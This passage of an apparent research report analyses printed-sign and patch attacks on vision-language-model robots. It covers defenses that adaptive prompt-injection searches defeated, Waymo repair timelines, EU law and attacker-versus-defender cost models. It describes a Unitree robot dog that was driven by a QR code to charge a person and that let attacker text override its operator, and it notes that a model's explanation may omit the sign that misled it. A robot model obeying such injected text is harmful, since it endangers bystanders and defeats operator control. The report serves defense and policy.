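Limiting the number of queries would do little to stop attacks that use signs. If a search takes 2,200 queries, as assumed earlier, an attacker with ten accounts could finish it in a month with about seven queries per account per day. A patch search like DURA's, with 204,800 queries, would be much easier to notice because it would need nearly 700 per account per day. Detecting query patterns is more promising, but a robot maker testing its own product would submit the same kind of queries as an attacker. The supplier would have to find out who its customers are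 to avoid blocking tests that make robots safer.

Query limits don't help if the attacker has an open copy of the model, because the attacker can then run the search on their own computer without querying the supplier. They also don't stop patches that transfer between models, like those of Lu, Yu and colleagues. Query limits therefore mainly protect robots that use a private model unlike any open one. They also slow down attackers who need a commercial VLM to fine-tune a sign's colors.

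### When attackers adapt

Most of these success rates come from tests in which the attacker did not account for the defense. Studies that let the attacker adapt have found much weaker protection.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) tested defenses against hidden instructions in text that AI agents read while using software tools. One defense, Spotlighting, marks the trusted text and tells the model to pay extra attention to it. Another repeats the user's request after the untrusted text so that the model doesn't lose track of it. The success rate of a standard set of attacks was as low as 1%, but an automated search against the defended models raised it above 95% for both defenses. Human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on the defense that repeats the request.

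Defenders have better prospects against patches. In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) compared 11 defenses using 13 attacks and 94,000 images. Attacks that took the defense into account substantially bypassed existing defenses, but defenses that use complex models or random elements, or that rely on a property all patches share, held up relatively well. The joint-sensor check relies on such a property. Zheng and colleagues also found that how accurately a defense locates patches is a poor guide to how well it protects, so makers should measure whether the defense lets the detector find the attacked object again.

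These results are a reason to discount some of the figures in this section. Zhu and colleagues tested RECLAIM on patches made in advance, so its 53% applies to attackers who don't know about it. The same caution applies to Samarakoon and colleagues' defenses. Two of them rely on a model to follow instructions about what to trust, like the ones that failed in *The Attacker Moves Second*. CertVLA's guarantee holds against attackers who adapt, but they can respond by printing a bigger patch. Attackers would struggle to use printed text against a distance sensor that controls the brakes, because the sensor doesn't process text.

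However, attackers need access to a defense to adapt to it. In the tests of text defenses, the search could try each attempt on the defended system and learn from the result. Someone who wants to mislead a delivery robot can rent the same VLM but can't query the maker's private filter or arbiter without the robot. If anyone can buy the robot, this protection lasts until the first attacker buys one. A company that runs its own fleet and never sells its robots can keep this protection longer.

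## How long it takes to fix machines already in use

Once a sign has started to mislead robots in service, a defense helps only when it reaches those robots. The *exposure window* is the time from the first use of an attack until it no longer works on the machines in use. In that time, the defender has to notice the problem, diagnose the cause, restrict where the machines may go, build a fix, test it, install it on every machine and confirm that it works. Some of these steps can overlap, and a company may skip the restriction if the danger seems small.

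No robot maker appears to have published dates for these steps after an attack with a printed sign. The best-documented repairs are Waymo's, because the company must report safety defects in its robotaxis to the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). These cases involve defects, not attacks, but they show how quickly a well-funded company can change the behavior of thousands of machines. Waymo also owns every car, an advantage most robot makers lack.

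### Six repairs at Waymo

On December 11, 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that another vehicle was towing backwards at an angle. Several minutes later, a second Waymo hit the same truck. Both cars made the same mistake because they ran the same software. A sign that misleads one delivery robot will probably mislead others in its fleet for the same reason. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 24E-013* (2024), the company began installing new software on December 20 and finished updating all 444 cars on January 12, which was 32 days after the crashes.

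Waymo decided to call this a recall only in February, after the fixes were complete. In US law, a recall is a formal notice of a defect and its remedy, and it doesn't require cars to go back to a workshop. The date of a recall therefore doesn't reliably show when the danger ended.

The table puts six of Waymo's repairs on one timeline. The dates come from the company's filings with NHTSA and, for the last row, from news reports up to the end of November 2026.

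| Defect | Cars | First known event | Driving restricted | Fix installed | Days from first event to last car |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting gates and chains | 1,212 | Dec 4, 2022 | None reported | Nov 7 to Dec 26, 2024 | 753 |
| Misjudging a towed truck | 444 | Dec 11, 2023 | None reported | Dec 20, 2023 to Jan 12, 2024 | 32 |
| Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Sept 22, 2025 | None reported | Nov 5 to 17, 2025 | 56 |
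| Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Apr 11, 2026 | Late April, and again on May 19 | June 16 to 29, 2026 | 79 |
| Entering flooded roads | 3,791 | Apr 20, 2026 | Apr 20, 2026 | Still in development in May 2026 | – |
| Driving in closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | October 2026 | Nov 11 in California, then nationwide | Not ready by Nov 30, 2026 | – |

Fixing the collisions with gates and chains took so long mainly because nobody treated them as urgent. NHTSA opened an investigation in May 2024 and asked about seven collisions since December 2022, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). Waymo was already improving its software in stages. It later told NHTSA about nine more collisions, the last of them on December 11, 2024, while it was still installing the final version. None of the collisions injured anyone. A fix for an attack that only makes delivery robots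 turn back might take just as long.

The school-bus case has the clearest record of the separate steps. In mid-September 2025, Waymo rolled out a software version that changed how its cars predict what other road users intend. The new version sometimes classified a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on while the bus still had its stop arm out. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) dates the first known case to September 22. Engineers found the cause in October while analyzing a rise in such events, and on October 30, 38 days after the first known case, a safety committee decided to send out a fix without waiting for the next scheduled release. Final testing took another six days, and installing the fix on every car took 12.

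### Restricting the machines before a fix exists

A company can keep its machines away from a danger before it knows how to fix them. On April 20, 2026, an empty Waymo car in San Antonio detected flood water on a road with a 40 mph limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. That same day, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the company changed its cars' maps and the weather conditions in which they may operate, so that they wouldn't drive when and where fast roads were likely to flood. All 3,791 cars had the restriction within the day. Waymo had no final remedy when it filed the report in May, and NHTSA's *ADS Software May Allow Vehicle to Drive onto a Flooded Roadway* (2026) reminded the company that it must file an amended report describing one.

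An interim restriction can end the exposure within hours, but the company then loses business until it has a fix. In November 2026, seven months after the San Antonio incident, several Waymos got stuck on flooded San Francisco streets and caused traffic jams. Waymo then paused its service there (Campbell, 2026, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*). The April restriction applied to faster roads, so this doesn't show that it failed, but Waymo was still dealing with floods partly by taking cars off the road.

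A deceptive sign would be harder to avoid in this way. Waymo can check a weather forecast or a list of planned roadworks, but it can't look up where an attacker will put a sign. If a company learns of one location, it can route its robots around it, but the attacker can then move the sign. To be safe, the company would have to restrict what its robots do rather than where they go, for example by making them ignore written text until the fix is ready. Engineers could build a switch for this in advance. Using it would have little effect on a robot that rarely needs to read, but a driverless car that ignored text might have to stay away from roadworks.

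### When an installed fix doesn't hold

Waymo has tried three times to keep its cars out of closed freeway lanes. In April 2026, six of them passed ramp-closure signs in Phoenix and drove into planned construction zones. The company restricted freeway driving until it had made what it calls operational mitigations, including better awareness of closures. Despite these changes, on May 18 seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes that were under construction.

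Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. The cars had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards, according to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). New software made the cars better at recognizing these zones, gave the zones priority over other hazards, and slowed a car that might already be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had driven into a zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on June 25, and all of them had the update by June 29.

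The fix worked for about three months at most. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and another three on November 9, based on the recall documents. None caused a collision or an injury. In one case, on November 5, three cars entered a construction closure on US Route 101, according to the Associated Press' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* (2026). California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways on November 11 because its cars kept entering construction zones despite the earlier corrections. The company then stopped using freeways nationwide. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’* reports that the California restriction will remain until Waymo corrects the problem.

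The company reacted much faster in May than in the fall. In May, seven cars went wrong on one day, and the company imposed a restriction the next day. In the fall, the incidents came a few at a time, and about six weeks passed between the first one and the ban. Scattered incidents are harder to recognize as a pattern, and an attacker who moves one sign from street to street would produce them too.

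Violations also continued after the school-bus fix. The Austin school district told NHTSA about five more in November 2025, after Waymo said it had updated the software, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Some of these might have involved cars still waiting for the update, since the installation didn't finish until November 17.

This can't explain what happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. According to the preliminary account in NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a Waymo stopped for a school bus and sent a query to a remote worker in Michigan about whether the bus had its signals on. The worker answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five human drivers also passed the bus. The old software had driven on because it determined that the car was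 in the way. This time the car waited for help, but the worker's mistake led to the same violation. A robot that refers a suspicious sign to a human could fail in the same way.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the school-bus fix was adequate. It covers 2,895 cars, and most of the incidents the agency had counted took place after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Most incidents could come after the fix even if it helped, because the defect had been in wide use for only two months before Waymo finished removing it. If there were 12 violations in those two months and 13 in the next four, for example, most would have come after the fix even though the monthly rate had nearly halved. Outsiders can't calculate the actual change because the total is concealed in NHTSA's public filing, as Bot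 Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After* (2026) points out. Waymo says it has received no school-bus citations since March 2026. A year after the installation, it is still unclear how well the fix worked.

### Which steps automation can shorten

Automation should help most with diagnosis. If a robot's camera recorded the sign that misled it, engineers can rerun the scene in software with the sign removed, reworded or recolored, and see which change restores the right decision. This takes about as little computing as the attacker's search for a sign that causes the wrong one. Detecting the attack is harder to automate. A program can search the logs for robots that changed course when text came into view, but it needs a way to tell bad changes from good ones, and the model's explanation may not mention the sign.

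Automation can also speed up building and testing a fix. Writing a rule or retraining a model still takes some human judgment about what the robot should do instead, but a company can run thousands of simulated tests in parallel. Tests on real machines take longer, but a company can't skip them, because some sensor attacks were much worse on a real robot arm than in simulation.

Installation is already automatic. Waymo took 12 days to install its school-bus fix because it released the fix in stages, which limits the damage if an update is faulty. It has good reason to be careful, since an earlier update caused the school-bus defect. Companies could install fixes for attacks faster, but this would increase the risk of introducing new faults.

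The school-bus dates allow a rough estimate of how much time automation could save. Noticing, diagnosing and building, the steps that computers do best, took 38 of the 56 days. If software made those steps ten times faster, they would take about four days and the whole repair would take about 22, which is only about two and a half times faster. Even if those steps took no time, testing and installation would still take 18 days.

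Confirming that a fix works in service may take longer than everything else, and faster computers don't help much. Suppose that before the fix, a robot went wrong in one of every 1,000 encounters with signs. If the true rate after the fix is p, the probability of seeing no failures in n encounters is

(1 − p)^n

If the failure rate p is still 1 in 1,000, the chance of 3,000 encounters without a failure is only 5%, so 3,000 clean encounters are good evidence that the rate has fallen. Showing that it has fallen to a tenth of its old level takes 30,000 clean encounters. A fleet with 500 such encounters a day would need six days to reach 3,000 and two months to reach 30,000.

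Defenders can test a fix more easily when they already have the attacker's sign. They can print it, put it up and send a robot past it repeatedly, confirming within a day that it no longer works. But this test doesn't show how the robot will respond to the next sign, which an attacker can design after seeing the old one fail. The exposure window would probably be longer against a persistent attacker than Waymo's record suggests, because a towed truck doesn't adapt to Waymo's updates.

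### Machines that belong to customers

Waymo can install a fix on all its cars because it owns them. Most cars belong to customers, who have to visit a dealer or accept a download, and many never do. NHTSA estimated in the 2010s that owners leave about a quarter of recalled vehicles unrepaired. The agency tracks how many remain unrepaired by requiring manufacturers to file eight quarterly reports and then three annual ones after each recall.

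Slow installation can lengthen exposure far more than slow engineering. Let u(t) be the share of machines that still lack the fix t days after its release. The average machine then stays vulnerable for

Σ u(t)

days, adding up all the days in the period of interest. Waymo took 12 days to install the school-bus fix. If it did so at a steady pace, the average car waited six days. Now suppose that customers bring in three-quarters of their machines at a steady pace over 18 months and never bring in the rest. Over the first two years, the repaired machines wait 270 days on average and the others remain vulnerable for all 730. The average is

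0.75 × 270 + 0.25 × 730 = 385 days

which is more than 60 times as long as for Waymo. Saving a month of engineering would hardly matter in such a fleet.

Fixes that owners can download should reach machines much faster than this, because nobody has to make an appointment. But a robot may spend months switched off or offline, and a factory may put off updating its robot arms in case the update disrupts production. A manufacturer also has less power to restrict machines it doesn't run. Waymo could take every car off the freeway at once, while a company that has sold its robots to thousands of owners may only be able to send them a warning.

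How long a fix takes can depend heavily on where the flaw is. In 2025, the security researchers Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre reported a hidden remote-access service in the Go1, a robot dog made by the Chinese company Unitree. The service ran through a central server, so Unitree could shut it down without owners having to do anything, and it did so soon after the finding became public.

Makris and Finisterre next found flaws in the robots themselves. In several models, including the Go2 dog and the G1 humanoid, the Bluetooth feature that owners use to connect the robot to Wi-Fi let someone nearby take full control of it. One infected robot could also infect others within range. The researchers first contacted Unitree in May 2025. By their account, the company stopped replying in July, and they published the flaws in September. Unitree then announced that it had completed most of the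 fixes and would soon distribute them. Owners waited at least four months for that promise, even though outsiders had found the flaws and done much of the diagnosis for free.

Those flaws let intruders into the robot's software, which a sign cannot do. A demonstration at the Black Hat security conference in August 2026 was closer to the attacks that Burbano and colleagues studied. A team called BT6 ran a Go2 with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER models and attacked it only through its standard camera and microphone. In one test, they showed it a QR code with an instruction to run up to a person and jump. The robot's behavior changed noticeably after it read the code, according to Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*. In another test, the robot picked up phrases spoken nearby and could become more aggressive. BT6 also describes cases in which the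 attacker's text or speech took priority over the operator, and the robot ignored or delayed later orders.

It isn't obvious who should fix this, because Unitree made the robot, Google made the model, and whoever connected the two decided how much the model could do with what it saw. Some of the danger would be easy to remove without changing the model. BT6 found that the robot's software includes a function for attacking people and a command that turns off obstacle avoidance. Unitree could delete the function and prevent models from using the command, and the same QR code would then do less harm.

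BT6 also found ways to forge messages that the robot uses during wireless updates, and ways around earlier fixes, so the installation step looks unsafe too. They also found that an attacker might be able to alter the part of the memory that the robot uses for a factory reset. If so, an owner who suspects a break-in can't be sure that either an update or a reset will clean the robot. Antipov mentions no response from Unitree to these findings.

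### What the law requires

Most legal deadlines are for reporting a problem rather than fixing it. In the US, a manufacturer that decides a vehicle has a safety defect must notify NHTSA within five working days. Waymo decided on the flooding recall on April 24, 2026, and NHTSA dates Waymo's report May 1, five working days later. The manufacturer must also provide a remedy, but the law sets no fixed deadline for developing a software fix.

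Carmakers have to follow two United Nations regulations in the European Union, Japan and some other countries, but not in the US. Regulation 155 requires manufacturers to have a system for managing cybersecurity. They must watch for attacks and vulnerabilities in vehicles on the road, deal with them within a reasonable time and report at least once a year to the authority that approved the vehicle. Regulation 156 covers software updates. Manufacturers must know what software each vehicle has, protect updates from tampering, and check that an update is safe and compatible before sending it out. The EU has applied both regulations to all new cars since July 2024.

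Regulation 156 can shorten or lengthen the time vehicles stay vulnerable. A manufacturer with good software records can identify the affected vehicles immediately. But if a fix changes something the authorities approved, such as how the car brakes, the manufacturer may need a new approval before installing it. The requirement protects drivers from careless updates but gives attackers more time.

Most other robots sold in the EU fall under the Cyber Resilience Act, which covers products with software in them. The Act excludes cars already covered by the vehicle rules and aircraft that need certification under aviation law. Its reporting duties began on September 11, 2026. A manufacturer that learns of an actively exploited vulnerability must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours, a fuller notification within 72 hours, and a final report within 14 days of having a fix or another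 corrective measure. These duties also cover robots sold before the Act took effect.

The Act's other main duties start on December 11, 2027. From then on, manufacturers may not sell products with known exploitable vulnerabilities. They must also fix new vulnerabilities without delay and provide security updates for a support period, normally at least five years. "Without delay" is stricter than "within a reasonable time", but it still doesn't set a number of days. The 14-day deadline for the final report only starts once there is a fix, so it doesn't apply to a manufacturer that never produces one.

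### Is a robot that obeys a false sign "vulnerable"?

None of these duties helps much against deceptive signs unless the law counts a robot's tendency to follow them as a vulnerability. The Cyber Resilience Act defines a vulnerability as a weakness, susceptibility or flaw that a cyber threat can exploit, and EU law defines a cyber threat as anything that could disrupt or damage computer systems or harm their users. Neither definition requires the attacker to send data over a network, so on a plain reading, a robot that drives into a crosswalk because of a poster has a vulnerability.

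It is harder to define the vulnerability. If it is the robot's general tendency to act on text it sees, every maker of a VLM-based robot already knows about it, because researchers have published it. From December 2027, such robots might be illegal to sell in the EU unless the maker can show that an attacker couldn't exploit the tendency in practice. Physical test results would then matter legally. For example, if a sign works only at close range, the tendency might count as exploitable on a delivery robot but not on a faster machine.

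If each working sign is a separate vulnerability instead, the manufacturer can sell the robot and block signs as people report them. This rule would be easier to comply with, but it would encourage manufacturers to block signs one at a time, which is the least effective kind of repair. A sensible regulator would probably compromise, for example by counting all the signs that one repair could stop as a single vulnerability. The Act doesn't mention signs, and no court appears to have ruled on the question.

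The 24-hour deadline applies only if there is reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited the vulnerability. A demonstration by researchers on their own robot, like BT6's, wouldn't count, and neither would a robot misreading an innocent advertisement. If a robot turns back at a false "street closed" sign, its maker may not know for weeks whether somebody put the sign there to mislead robots, to keep cars out of the street or as a joke. The 24 hours start when the manufacturer becomes aware of the exploitation, so a company that doesn't investigate strange detours may never have to report an attack. The Act also requires reports of severe incidents that affect a product's security, and a crash caused by a sign might qualify.

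Regulation 155 is a worse fit because it defines cybersecurity as protecting vehicles from cyber threats to their electrical or electronic components, and a sign leaves those components working as designed. But its examples of threats include false satellite-navigation signals, which also mislead a car from outside without breaking into it. A laser aimed at a lidar closely resembles that example, while a poster resembles it less. If a poster counted as a cyber threat, it would be hard to explain why a misleading lane marking didn't.

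Under US vehicle law, a problem can be a safety defect even if no attacker is involved. One of Waymo's two November 2026 recalls concerned how its cars respond to people directing traffic. A car had followed a police officer's directions, something then briefly blocked the officer from view, and a collision followed, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). Waymo finished updating its cars on November 6, about two weeks before it filed the recall. If misjudging a real officer's directions is a defect, obeying a fake sign could be one too, whatever the intentions of the person who put it up. The manufacturer would then have to report and fix the problem, but this duty covers only motor vehicles. NHTSA has no authority over a robot arm in a warehouse or a robot dog in a park.

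## A worked comparison of attacker and defender costs

Nobody has published what both sides spent on a real attack with a printed sign. A simple model can still show which costs matter most, but its numbers are illustrative. Let Q be the number of queries in the search and q the price of each. Let n be the number of placements before the fix, d the cost of a placement, r the chance that a placement gets the attacker caught, F the penalty in dollars and p the success rate in the field. The attacker's average cost for one success is

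C = (Qq/n + d + rF) / p

The attacker pays for the search only once, so each placement carries 1/n of its cost. Dividing by p accounts for placements that fail.

Suppose a placement costs $20, as before, and the risk of arrest adds $100, such as a 2% chance of a $5,000 penalty. A reasonable guess is that half of the placements succeed. When Han and colleagues optimized DURA patches on a model trained on recordings of real robots, OpenVLA failed 79% of its simulated tasks, compared with 24% without a patch, so the patches raised the failure rate by about 55 percentage points.

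With ten placements, the formula gives these results:

| Cost of the search | Search cost per placement | Other costs per placement | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free | $0 | $120 | $240 |
| $10 | $1 | $120 | $242 |
| $2,048 | $205 | $120 | $650 |

The $10 search is close to the earlier estimate for a CHAI sign. The $2,048 search is DURA's default query budget at one cent per query, twice the price assumed earlier. Replacing the $2,048 search with the $10 one saves the attacker $408 per success, but making the $10 search free saves only $2 more. Cheaper search therefore helps attackers a lot until placements cost more than the search, which happens after about 17 placements for the $2,048 search and with the first placement for the $10 search.

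An attacker who expects few placements can run a shorter search. DURA's smallest tested budget would cost $128 at the same price. If p is the margin by which each search's patches beat an ordinary picture, it is 22% for the short search and 73% for the long one. With these values, the short search costs less per success for up to five placements, and the long one costs less from six.

### Faster repair when search is cheap

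Now suppose the attacker puts up one sign or patch a day until a fix reaches every machine. The table compares a fix that takes two days with one that takes 32, the time Waymo took after its cars hit a towed truck.

| Cost of the search | Time to fix | Expected successes | Cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2,048 | 32 days | 16 | $368 |
| $2,048 | 2 days | 1 | $2,288 |
| $10 | 32 days | 16 | $241 |
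| $10 | 2 days | 1 | $250 |

Fast repair makes each successful attack about six times as expensive when search is expensive, because the attacker can spread the search cost over only two placements. If search is cheap, fast repair raises the cost of a successful attack by only 4%, because there is little search cost to spread.

Whether this deters an attacker depends on how much a success is worth to them. If it is worth $500, each placement brings in $250 on average and costs $120, so the attacker gains $130. At that rate, the attacker recovers the cost of the $2,048 search after 16 placements, so a company that always finished its repairs within two weeks would deter them. The attacker recovers the cost of the $10 search with the first placement and still profits if the company makes the fix in two days. If a success is worth less than $240, the attacker loses money on average even when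 the search is free.

When search is cheap, fast repair limits the damage by cutting the expected number of successes from 16 to one. But attacking is still attractive, so a company shouldn't expect fast repair to deter attackers.

Majumdar and Chavan found something similar when they varied the cost of the attacker's effort in their model. With the cheapest attacks they tried, the defender did best by spending all its extra money on repair rather than on finding flaws first. Attacks still succeeded 73% of the time, but the expected time under a successful attack was 0.30 units, compared with 0.79 for a defender that could pay only for finding flaws, and the total cost was 38% lower. At twice that attack cost, attacks succeeded 58% of the time against both defenders, but the one with faster repair spent less than half as long under a successful attack.

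The formula probably exaggerates the damage from slow repair, because it includes placements after an arrest. With a 2% risk of arrest per placement, an attacker has a 52% chance of completing 32 placements without being arrested. If an arrest ends the attack, the expected number of placements falls to about 24 and the expected number of successes to 12. This correction hardly changes the estimates for a two-day attack.

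### What the defender pays

The defender's cost has three parts. Let E be the cost of engineering, S the income lost under an interim restriction and H the average harm per success. The total is

E + S + npH

where np is the expected number of successes. Engineering costs are the hardest to find, so assume that a fix takes ten engineers two weeks at $5,000 a week each, or $100,000.

Stopping Waymo's whole California service would cost the company roughly $1 million a day in lost fares, if fares elsewhere in the state are similar to those in San Francisco. Waymo completed about 51,000 rides a day in California in September 2026 (Hubbard, 2026, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*), and its average fare in San Francisco was $19.69 (Axios, 2026, *Tesla's robotaxis win on price, lose on wait times*).

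That estimate fits the accounts of Waymo's parent company, Alphabet. Hong (2026), in *Waymo’s backers valued it at $126 billion*, reports that the division containing Waymo and several other businesses had revenue of $372 million in the third quarter, or about $4 million a day, which is the most Waymo could have earned nationwide. A stoppage would cost Waymo somewhat less than the lost fares, because parked cars use no electricity and need less cleaning. But the division lost $2.05 billion that quarter while Waymo was expanding, so a delay to the expansion might worry the company more than the lost fares.

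Partial restrictions cost much less. During the freeway pause, Waymo's California rides averaged about 288,000 a week in July and August 2026, down from a peak of 330,400 in April. At the same fare, the difference is worth about $120,000 a day. Hubbard notes that the dip coincided with the pause, but other factors, such as lower summer demand, could have contributed.

The National Safety Council's *Costs of Motor-Vehicle Injuries* gives average US costs of harm from crashes for 2024. A crash without injuries costs $6,600 per damaged vehicle. A death costs $2.05 million in lost earnings, medical care and other economic losses, or $14.4 million including lost quality of life. The council recommends the broader measure for deciding whether a safety improvement is worth its cost. A visible but not disabling injury costs $253,000 on that measure.

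Suppose that out of 100 successes, 90 only spoil a $20 ride, nine damage one vehicle each, and one causes a visible injury. The average harm is about $3,100 per success, and four-fifths of it comes from the single injury. The next table applies this average to the California service, with one placement a day. It assumes that a two-day fix doubles the cost of engineering and that a restriction stops the attack completely.

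| Response | Engineering | Lost fares | Harm | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fix in 32 days, no restriction | $100,000 | $0 | $50,000 | $150,000 |
| Fix in 2 days, no restriction | $200,000 | $0 | $3,000 | $203,000 |
| Fix in 32 days, partial restriction after 2 days | $100,000 | $3.6 million | $3,000 | $3.7 million |
| Fix in 32 days, no service after 2 days | $100,000 | $30 million | $3,000 | $30 million |

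The slow fix is the cheapest response here, because the faster one costs an extra $100,000 and prevents only $47,000 of harm. But if a regulator restricts the service, or the company does so as a precaution, each day of delay costs at least $120,000. Most of the value of fast repair then comes from restoring the service sooner.

The partial restriction prevents 15 successful attacks for $3.6 million, so it is worthwhile only if the average successful attack does more than about $240,000 of harm, roughly the cost of one visible injury. Stopping the service is worthwhile only if a successful attack does $2 million of harm on average, as it would if one in seven killed somebody. A company may bear a much smaller share of the harm than of the lost fares, in which case it would restrict the service less often than the public would want.

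Even the cheapest response costs the defender far more than the attack costs the attacker. An attacker who spends $10 on the search bears $3,850 in costs over 32 days, including the risk of arrest, while the defender loses $150,000. If the company restricts its service after two days, it loses $3.7 million to an attack that cost $250. A saboteur who wants to hurt the company rather than its passengers would therefore hope that it restricts service.

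### Fleet size and a shared model

So far, each sign has had one chance to mislead one robot. If k robots pass it, the attacker's cost per success becomes

C = (Qq/n + d + rF) / (kp)

Waymo's cars drove 33.3 million miles in California in the third quarter, according to Hubbard, or about 362,000 a day. If those miles were spread evenly over 10,000 miles of road (an assumed figure), Waymo cars would pass each point about 36 times a day. A sign that stayed up for a day and misled the cars on half of those passes would produce 18 successes. With ten such signs and a $10 search, each success would cost the attacker about $7 instead of $242.

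Doubling the number of cars on the same streets would halve the attacker's cost per success. If the fleet doubled by expanding to twice as many cities instead, that cost would stay the same, though attackers would have more places to choose from.

Eighteen cars going wrong at the same corner should attract attention quickly. A slow attack is easier to miss in a large fleet. Waymo reported 201 collisions in California that quarter, counting any contact, however minor, or about 70 every 32 days. If one success in ten caused a crash, 16 successes would add fewer than two collisions, too few to notice in the total.

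A larger fleet spreads the defender's engineering costs over more cars. A $100,000 fix would cost Waymo $22 for each of its 4,488 cars, but would cost a company with 45 cars about $2,200 each. But the whole fleet also shares the weakness. Rivers reports that Waymo's two November recalls both covered cars with its fifth- and sixth-generation driving systems, so newer hardware hadn't removed either problem. A company that finds a shared weakness may have to restrict every car, so lost fares also grow with the fleet.

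If several companies use the same model, an attacker can spread the cost of one search over attacks on all their robots. This saves little when the search costs $10, but with the $2,048 search, going from ten placements to 30 lowers the cost per success from $650 to $377. Sharing a model also helps the companies if its supplier makes one fix for all of them.

If each company defends only itself, much of the spending may just shift attacks from one company to another. Suppose one company reduces a sign's success rate against its robots from 50% to 5%. With the $10 search and ten placements, each success now costs the attacker $2,420, so an attacker who doesn't care whose robots go wrong will target a competitor's. Bono argues, again outside the formal model, that this leads companies to spend too much on private defenses. The example shows why, since the first company's gain is partly its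 competitor's loss.

### Changing the assumptions

The next table shows how other assumptions affect an attack with a $10 search. Each pair of figures compares fixes that take 32 days with fixes that take two.

| Assumption | Cost per success (32 days / 2 days) | Expected successes over 32 days (32 days / 2 days) |
|---|---|---|
| Original assumptions | $241 / $250 | 16 / 1 |
| Attacker doesn't fear arrest | $41 / $50 | 16 / 1 |
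| Failures are fully correlated, and the attacker stops if the first sign fails | $124 / $190 | 16 / 1 |
| 100 remote displays a day at $2 each | $4.01 / $4.10 | 1,600 / 100 |
| New search after each fix | $241 / $250 | 16 / 16 |

If attackers don't fear arrest, we can drop the $100 for risk, and a success costs them about a sixth as much. Attacks then become worthwhile to people who gain much less from them. The $2,048 search also exceeds the other costs for longer, until about 102 placements. But the attacker still has to put up each sign, and fast repair still prevents 15 of the 16 successes.

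Robots with the same model may all obey a sign or all ignore it. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the attacker still averages 16 successes from 32 placements, but will get either none or 32. An attacker who can see what the first robot does can stop after one failure, which roughly halves the cost per success. The defender faces a greater risk of many robots going wrong at once, though such a failure should be easier to notice.

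**Remote displays.** An attacker who takes control of digital billboards, or buys advertising on them, can show a sign in a hundred places without visiting any of them. This removes defenders' main protection against physical attacks, which is that somebody has to go out and put up each sign. If each display costs $2, including the risk of arrest, a two-day fix still prevents 94% of successes, but 100 remain, at about $4 each. The price of search matters again, since the $2,048 search would raise the cost of each success to $24.

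Suppose one success in 1,000 kills ten people. At $14.4 million per death, this adds $144,000 to the average harm per success. Cutting the repair time from 32 days to two is then worth $2.2 million instead of $47,000, which easily justifies the extra engineering. But if an attacker chooses a time and place where a single success would be catastrophic, even a two-day fix comes too late. As Majumdar and Chavan point out, learning from an incident can prevent a repeat but not the original harm. Only testing before the attack, or a safeguard that works whatever is on the sign, would help.

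The price of search hardly matters to this attacker either. If each placement carried a 50% chance of a prison sentence that the attacker would pay $1 million to avoid, a success would cost about $1 million, whether the search cost $10 or $2,048. An attacker who didn't care about prison would pay $60 per success with the $10 search.

Letting the attacker search again after each fix reverses the result for ordinary attacks. If each fix blocks only the current sign, the attacker can spend another $10 to find a new one. With a fix every two days, the attacker runs 16 searches in 32 days and gets the same 16 successes as before, at $250 each. The attacker spends $4,000 in total, while the defender spends $1.6 million on 16 fixes at $100,000 each without reducing the number of successes. Expensive searches would protect the defender here, because repeating the $2,048 search every two days raises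 the cost of each success to $2,288.

In practice, the attacker also needs time to notice that a sign has stopped working. If noticing takes three failed placements after every fix, the attacker gets about six successes in 32 days and pays $610 for each. Fast repair then helps the defender again, though much less than it does against an attacker who gives up after the first fix.

A defender can do better by making each fix cover more signs. Suppose the working signs fall into four families and each fix blocks one family. With a fix every two days, the attacker runs out of signs after eight days and four successful attacks, and the defender has spent $400,000. A single fix that blocked all four families would be worth paying up to $400,000 for, even before counting the three successful attacks it would prevent.
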